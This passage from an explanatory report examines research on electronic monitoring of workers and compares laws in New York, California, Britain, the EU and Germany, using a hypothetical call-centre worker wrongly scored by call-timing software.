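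The evidence on the purpose of monitoring is less clear. Monitoring for safety or administrative reasons correlated at 0.20 with task performance, compared with −0.05 when employers gave no purpose. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. No study in this version measured stress when the stated purpose was to help workers develop, where one might most expect monitoring to be harmless.

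Siegel, König and Jörg (2025), in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, looked for these benefits in real workplaces. They collected 391 questionnaires from industrial workers at 29 German organisations and counted how many of 15 monitoring techniques each person reported. Stress was 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale for each additional technique that an organisation's workers reported on average. Job satisfaction and engagement had no clear relationship with monitoring.

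The link between monitoring and stress was not reliably weaker when supervisors consulted their staff, when works councils (the elected bodies that represent employees in German firms) were influential, or when the monitoring had a helpful purpose. In organisations where workers saw the monitoring as more helpful to their development, its relationship with satisfaction was more negative. The researchers call it "puzzling" that purpose had no effect and suggest that Germany's strong legal protections may make the employer's stated purpose less important.

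With only 29 organisations, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also measured how much supervisors consulted workers in general, not whether workers had a say in introducing a scanner or in what to do with its data. Siegel and his colleagues note that earlier laboratory studies did find benefits when people had a say in the monitoring itself.

### Who sees the data

*Who's watching you?* (Wolff, Niessen and colleagues, 2025) asked 886 people to imagine working with software that monitored them. In some versions only the employee could see the data, and in others the manager could too. When managers had access, people expected more invasion of privacy and more anxiety about being judged, and they were less willing to accept the software. The effect was weaker among people who strongly believed that companies should be open with data.

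A good relationship with the manager, the manager's leadership style and support from a works council all failed to soften these reactions, even when the software reduced the employee's workload. People may react differently to a real system than to an imagined one, but the result suggests that a good relationship with the manager is a poor substitute for restricting access.

Employees can also benefit from access to the data that managers see. *Uncovering the Mitigating Psychological Response to Monitoring Technologies*, a study of police body cameras, challenges the usual assumption that only supervisors and other evaluators see the data. For example, a police officer who can retrieve the footage could use it to answer a false complaint, so the camera would protect her as well as restrict her behaviour.

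### Control or trust?

Agency theory, which comes from economics, gives the main reason to expect monitoring to work. An employer pays for effort that it can't fully observe, and workers may prefer to do less for the same pay. In a simple version, a worker slacks off when

g > p × L

where g is what he gains by slacking off, p is the chance that his employer finds out and L is what he would then lose. If an easy afternoon is worth £10 to him and he could lose a £200 bonus, he slacks off only when the chance of detection is below 5%. Monitoring raises that chance, so it should increase effort and reduce misconduct.

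The fuel experiment fits this theory well, but the pooled results don't. Performance did not improve on average, and counterproductive behaviour was slightly more common under monitoring.

One good defence of agency theory is that many systems measure effort badly. Ravid told Scientific American that people find ways round monitoring, such as tapping the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch. A keystroke counter does little to help an employer catch them, so the theory would not predict much improvement in performance.

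Other explanations start from how monitoring affects workers' motivation. Siegel's team cites the economist Bruno Frey, who argued in 1993 that monitoring signals distrust and that workers may respond by putting in less effort. It also cites research on autonomy, which predicts that demanding work causes more strain when people have little freedom in how they do it. Unlike agency theory, these accounts can explain why monitoring might increase stress without improving performance.

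*Adverse effects of control?* (Herz and Zihlmann, 2024) reports the most direct test, a field experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Adding a control mechanism to an existing working relationship reduced performance on challenging tasks but had no effect on simple ones. The drop came mainly from workers who had previously shown motives other than money, and who therefore needed a deterrent less and had more motivation to lose.

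Distrust doesn't fully explain the results either. On Upwork, the faster workers did worse when the client stopped monitoring them and gave no reason, although switching off the software should have signalled trust. Agency theory could explain that decline, but not why giving a reason prevented it. The simplest account of both Upwork results is that people work less well when decisions about them seem arbitrary.

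Agency theory is therefore most useful where the employer can measure what it wants, as with fuel. Motivation matters more in work that depends on judgement, such as calming an upset customer, because a worker can meet every measured target and still do the work badly.

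## Notice, data limits, human review and bargaining

Apart from the bans on emotion recognition, most laws let employers monitor staff on certain conditions. The employer may have to tell workers, avoid monitoring certain places, collect less data, have a person check the results or negotiate with staff. These conditions protect workers from different harms, and some do very little for a worker whose score is wrong.

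Suppose Rosa's call centre uses software that scores workers on how long their calls last. Rosa handles life insurance claims, and bereaved callers need more time than people renewing car insurance. The software times her calls correctly but doesn't account for the type of call, so it gives her one of the lowest scores in the building and recommends dismissing her.

### Telling workers about monitoring

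The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2021) requires employers in New York to notify new staff if they monitor phone calls, e-mail or internet use. According to JD Supra, the requirement took effect on 7 May 2022. Employees must acknowledge the notice, and employers must also post it where monitored staff can easily see it. The law exempts public employers, as well as system maintenance that doesn't target a particular person.

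Rosa would learn almost nothing from this notice, which need only say that her employer may monitor her communications "at any and all times and by any lawful means". The employer doesn't have to mention scores, targets or what happens to people who miss them. The law covers communications, so it probably doesn't require notice of a wristband that measures her pulse.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each one after that. According to Goldberg Segalla's *New York Enacts Law Mandating Employee Consent of Electronic Monitoring*, workers can't sue, and Connecticut and Delaware already had similar laws. No fine under New York's law has been widely reported. Many employers may well comply, since they only have to add a standard paragraph to their hiring papers.

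California's AB 1898 would have required much more. Employers would have had to give workers written notice at least 90 days before first using an AI tool to monitor them or help make decisions about them (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1898*, 2026). The notice would have stated the tool's purpose, what data it collected, how long the employer would keep the data, which job roles could see them, and any quota and the possible penalty for missing it.

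With this notice, Rosa would have known three months before the launch that the software timed calls and that she could lose her job over a low score. Her union would have received the notice too, in time to ask why a death claim counted the same as a renewal.

Employers objected that the definitions were too broad. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a tool that merely "assists" a decision could include basic scheduling software. It said every employee would receive a yearly list of tools that might not affect them, and feared the lists would reveal how organisations protect their buildings. Local governments said the bill would cover door badges and messaging apps, and called it too expensive and too dangerous for public agencies.

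Legislators had already removed a provision that effectively let workers block a tool by refusing to sign the notice. They also dropped a requirement to disclose the tool's calculations, which employers considered proprietary. Cost remained a problem. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1898* (2026) estimated that the state would spend more than $150,000 on notices to its own staff, and that enforcement could cost the Labor Commissioner millions of dollars. The commissioner's staff would have had to judge, for example, whether an employer had properly described a tool's training data.

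On 14 May 2026 the Assembly Appropriations Committee (2026) held the bill, which stopped its progress. The committee also held AB 2027, a bill on prohibited uses of worker data, but advanced AB 1883, the emotion recognition bill, with amendments.

The complaint about definitions was reasonable, because a worker who receives 40 notices about harmless software may not read the one that matters. But a narrower bill could have required notice only of tools that set quotas or influence pay, discipline or dismissal, which would still have covered Rosa's score. Supporters cited a 2025 ExpressVPN study in which only 22% of workers knew when their employer was monitoring them. ExpressVPN sells privacy software, so it has an interest in that result, but New York's vague notice would do little to inform workers even if the true figure were much higher.

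### Keeping monitoring out of the bathroom

A California law forbids employers to monitor employees in workplace bathrooms without a court order (CalMatters, *AB 1331*, 2026). Employees may also leave tracking devices outside, unless the law requires them to stay available during breaks. California already banned audio and video recording in workplace bathrooms and changing rooms, so the new law mainly adds protection from other sensors, such as location trackers.

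The law has several exceptions. An employer may require staff to carry a badge or personal alarm into the bathroom for identification or safety, provided the device doesn't record sound or video and has no built-in AI. It may also check its tools for each entry and exit, so it can work out how long somebody was inside. Even without that exception, Rosa's phone system would show the same absence. The warehouse quota laws deal with this problem more directly by protecting time to use the toilet.

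An earlier draft went further than the final law and would have banned collecting data on how often workers used bathrooms, locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*. The final law caps penalties at $500 per violation.

The law's ban covers surveillance tools whether or not they use AI, although the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored the law, describes it as a ban on AI surveillance in bathrooms.

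### Collecting less data

In Britain, limits on workplace data come from general data protection law. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces that law, published guidance on monitoring workers. An employer should define its purpose, choose the least intrusive way to achieve it, and tell workers what it is doing and why. If the monitoring is likely to put workers' rights at high risk, the employer must assess its impact before starting. The ICO also expects employers to consult workers or their representatives unless they have a good reason not to.

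A proper assessment could have prevented Rosa's low score. If asked about the software, the claims team would probably have said that their calls take longer. Once the system is running, Rosa can ask for a copy of her data and challenge inaccuracies. But her call times are accurate, so the right to correct them doesn't help her. She has to argue that the employer drew the wrong conclusion from them.

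The guidance isn't binding, but the ICO can enforce the law behind it. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers at 38 leisure centres. The ICO found that the employers had not shown why they needed biometric data when they could have used cards or fobs, and that they had not clearly offered staff an alternative. Rosa's case would be harder, because a card records attendance about as well as a fingerprint, but an employer that wants to measure the speed of calls has no obvious substitute.

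### When the software company shares the data

Even if an employer limits its own use of data, the monitoring software it bought may send the data to other companies. In May 2026, researchers from Northeastern, Vanderbilt and Berkeley published an investigation of nine monitoring platforms, including Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and When I Work. According to Northeastern University, the researchers signed up as an employer, created worker accounts, logged in as an employee and captured the data that the websites and apps sent to other companies.

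All nine platforms shared identifying details, such as names, e-mail addresses and employers. The researchers recorded 121 instances, and the recipients included Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The platforms also sent information about online activity, such as the pages a worker visited and the device used, to 145 outside domains. One of those domains belonged to Yandex, the company behind a Russian search engine. Three platforms had features that could track a worker's precise location even when the app was in the background, and three could require access to a phone's motion sensors before the worker clocked in.

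The 145 domains include Stripe, which processes payments, and a tool that websites use to manage measurement code, so not all of them are advertisers or data brokers. The researchers could see what data left the app but not what the recipients did with it. Their method would also miss anything a software company later passed on from its own servers, so total sharing could be larger.

Only four of the nine companies responded when the researchers shared their findings with them, according to Northeastern University (2026). The researchers want lawmakers to ban the sale or sharing of worker data and to limit how long companies can keep it.

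The investigation shows why a promise from Rosa's own employer is not enough. If the employer doesn't know where its software sends her data, it can't give her accurate notice or ask the recipients to delete the data. The investigation doesn't show that performance scores like hers reach other employers.

### California's rule on dismissal by software

SB 947 applies closer to the point where Rosa would be harmed. From 1 July 2027, a Californian employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) gives the enacted text, which treats three degrees of reliance differently:

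- If the software's output is the only basis for the decision, the decision is illegal.
- If the output is the primary basis, a person must corroborate it before the employer acts.
- If the output is a minor factor, the employer has no duty to corroborate it.

Under the law, an employer can still base a dismissal mainly on a score if a person confirms it. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) makes the law sound stricter by describing it as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

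The weakness is that the reviewer may use, as confirmation, "data that was collected or used to produce" the score. In Rosa's case those data are her call times, which are correct. A reviewer who looks only at them will find that her calls are long and may confirm the dismissal, although listening to a few calls would soon show why they are long. If the reviewer concludes that the score is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

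Suppose the software recommends dismissing 20 people and is wrong about eight. In two cases it attributed a colleague's calls to the employee. In the other six, as in Rosa's case, the timings were correct but the conclusion drawn from them was wrong. Checking the timings against the phone records could save the first two people's jobs but wouldn't help the other six.

The law lists other evidence a reviewer can choose to use, such as managers' evaluations, work samples and witness interviews. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a note by CDF Labor Law, a firm that advises employers, instead says the reviewer "will need to" look at such material. The firm also advises employers to use a trained reviewer and keep a record, which is sensible, but the law requires neither.

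When the employer tells Rosa she is dismissed, it must also give her a written notice. In the notice, the employer must state that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output, and it must give her somebody to contact. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data. This would help her find the mistake, but only after she had lost her job, and the employer does not have to reconsider. The office workers interviewed for *Algorithmic Power or Punishment* wanted a chance to explain before anybody else saw the result.

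### How the bill changed

Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records that the veto still stood in March 2026. The bill would have required employers to notify workers about a wide range of automated systems before anything went wrong. Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and wanted a law aimed at specific misuse.

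Fisher Phillips (2026) explains that the new bill dropped advance notice and required notice only after a decision. The bill initially banned tools that try to predict employees' behaviour, but the final law bans only predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and punishing them for it. A comparison with the draft in California Legislature's *SB 947* and older CalMatters summaries shows that the bill also lost several other protections.

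| | Earlier 2026 drafts | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| When a person must review a score | Whenever it assists the decision | When the employer primarily relies on it |
| What the review involves | An independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly with the same data |
| What the worker can request | A copy of the past 12 months' data | A description of the data |
| Customer ratings | Not allowed as the only or main input | No such limit, and reviews can serve as corroboration |
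| Who can go to court | The worker, a prosecutor or the Labor Commissioner | A prosecutor or the Labor Commissioner |
| Workers who are not employees | Covered, including when an app deactivates them | Not covered |

The change from an investigation to corroboration matters most for Rosa, because an independent investigator would have had to look beyond the score. SB 947 also covers only discipline and dismissal, so it would not require anyone to check the score if her employer used it to refuse her a promotion or give her worse shifts.

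The law does not define "primarily", so an employer could claim that Rosa's score was only one factor among many. A rule on the burden of proof reduces this problem. Once a prosecutor or the commissioner shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules, which would be difficult without records.

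The definition of an automated decision system leaves another gap, because it covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, but not a database. If a manager sorted a plain list of call times and dismissed Rosa for being the slowest, the law might not apply, even though she would lose her job for the same bad reason.

### Is a $500 penalty enough?

Violations of SB 947 carry a civil penalty of $500 each. Suppose that a careful review takes a manager two hours and costs the employer $120. An employer that cared only about money would skip the review if

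120 > p × 500

where p is the chance of having to pay the penalty. This is true whenever p is below 24%. The calculation leaves out punitive damages and legal fees, which enforcers can also seek, and reinstatement, which CDF Labor Law lists among the remedies. An employer that takes those seriously has a much better reason to comply.

Much will depend on the Labor Commissioner, who is free not to enforce the law, as with the emotion recognition ban. When the same office asked warehouse employers about their quotas, most never answered. Employees can't sue under SB 947, so a worker like Rosa would have to persuade the commissioner or a prosecutor to take her case.

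California's new monitoring rules have no enforcement record yet. KQED's *California’s New AI ‘Bossware’ Laws Are About to Take Effect* (October 2026) reported that it was unclear how many employers realised their existing software might break the rules.

### Human review in Europe

The EU's general data protection law already restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that software makes alone. Courts have examined whether people were really involved in such decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers whom Uber had cut off from its app after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their role was little more than symbolic.

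In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about credit scores, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could cover a manager who signs whatever dismissal letters the software recommends. California would ask that manager to corroborate the score, whereas a European court might treat the decision as automated despite the signature.

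The EU's Platform Work Directive gives more detailed protection to people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers, even if they are self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

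Under the directive, if Rosa delivered meals and lost her account because the app ignored a closed bridge, she could make the platform respond to that point. SB 947 would give her less if she were an employee and nothing if she were an independent contractor. The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. These evaluations could reveal that the app penalises everyone who delivers across the river.

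Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A courier generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the state has passed its own law. The European Commission usually sends formal letters to late states some weeks after such a deadline, so an official list of them is unlikely before 2027.

### Risk duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is meant to catch faulty systems before employers use them. Besides its ban on emotion recognition, it classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to recruit, promote or dismiss people, to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

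The company that supplies the system has most of the duties. It must manage foreseeable risks, use suitable training data, test the system's accuracy, document its limits and design it so that a person can oversee it. The employer must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

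These duties would help Rosa if the supplier had tested the software on claims calls, or had warned that it was suitable only for sales. An employer that ignored such a warning would break the rules. But a system can be accurate on average and still be wrong about a small specialist team, and the employer doesn't have to show that every score is right. The duty to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights mainly binds public bodies, so Rosa's private employer could skip the assessment most likely to uncover her problem.

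### Works councils and union agreements

Rosa would have more influence if she and her colleagues could negotiate the rules before the software arrived. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils this power. An employer with a works council needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

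If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a decision that takes the place of an agreement. If the employer goes ahead without an agreement or a board decision, the works council can ask a court to stop it. In Rosa's case, a works council could insist that the software compare claims calls only with other claims calls, or that supervisors see only team averages.

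In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court overturned a conciliation board's decision that let an insurer continuously record and analyse many measures of its claims handlers' work. The court held that such extensive monitoring violated the employees' right to privacy. An agreement with workers' representatives therefore doesn't guarantee that monitoring is lawful.

Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a works council, though those that do tend to be large. In the small German survey by Siegel, König and Jörg, influential works councils also did not reliably weaken the link between monitoring and stress.

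American workers depend on union contracts instead. The Teamsters' agreement with the parcel company UPS, which covers about 340,000 workers, bars UPS from dismissing a driver for a first offence based solely on GPS data, unless the driver was dishonest. The 2023 agreement also bars cameras that face the driver.

Suppose a driver stops for 40 minutes because of a medical emergency at a customer's house, and GPS records the stop. UPS can't dismiss him for a first offence on the GPS record alone, and he can dispute any punishment through the contract's grievance procedure. The limit on dismissal protects him less if he has an earlier offence or if the company believes he lied about the stop. A driver who gives a confused account of a stressful afternoon could therefore be in a weaker position than one who took too long over lunch.

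This sort of agreement can be more precise than a general law, because the people who negotiate it know the job. But only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. SB 947 lets a union waive the law's protections if its contract clearly says so, sets out pay and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". The law doesn't specify how strong that protection must be. A well-organised union could use the waiver to negotiate a better procedure, but a weak one might give up the law's protections in exchange for something else.

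### Why the labour side wants more

A coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California* in October 2026, about two weeks after Newsom signed the four workplace laws. According to Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, the report draws on the experience of 25 workers in fields such as health care, warehousing, cleaning and software. The report treats the new laws as a baseline and argues that they are not comprehensive enough.

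The coalition wants workers to have the right to appeal decisions, to know when and how employers use monitoring software, and to see and correct their data. It also wants a wider ban on intrusive uses, protection for all workers, and the power for them to enforce their own rights. These demands match much of what legislators removed or rejected in 2026. AB 1898 would have required notice of monitoring, and earlier drafts of SB 947 would have given workers a copy of their data and the right to sue.

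Víctor Sánchez, who leads one of the organisations behind the report, told Lansing that some workers had been dismissed and could not find out who to speak to. SB 947 should help, since the employer must now name a contact, but it doesn't require that contact to hear an appeal. Twenty-five workers are enough to show that such things happen but too few to show how common they are, particularly if the coalition found them through unions and campaign groups.

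The strongest argument for the coalition's position is that Rosa knows why her calls are long, and her employer may not. A right to appeal would let her explain this to someone who had to respond, and would cost the employer little unless it dismissed many people based on their scores. The argument for requiring notice of every AI tool is weaker, for the reasons employers gave against AB 1898.

The coalition doesn't expect federal regulation soon. Congress has not passed either of two relevant bills from 2023. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would require disclosure and restrict what employers collect, and the No Robot Bosses Act would require human oversight of automated decisions. Australia also has no national law devoted to workplace surveillance. New South Wales has required 14 days' notice of camera, computer and location monitoring since 2005, and a parliamentary committee in Victoria recommended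 a dedicated state law in May 2025.

In California, the coalition is now working on local rules in four regions. SB 947 allows cities and counties to give employees equal or greater protection.
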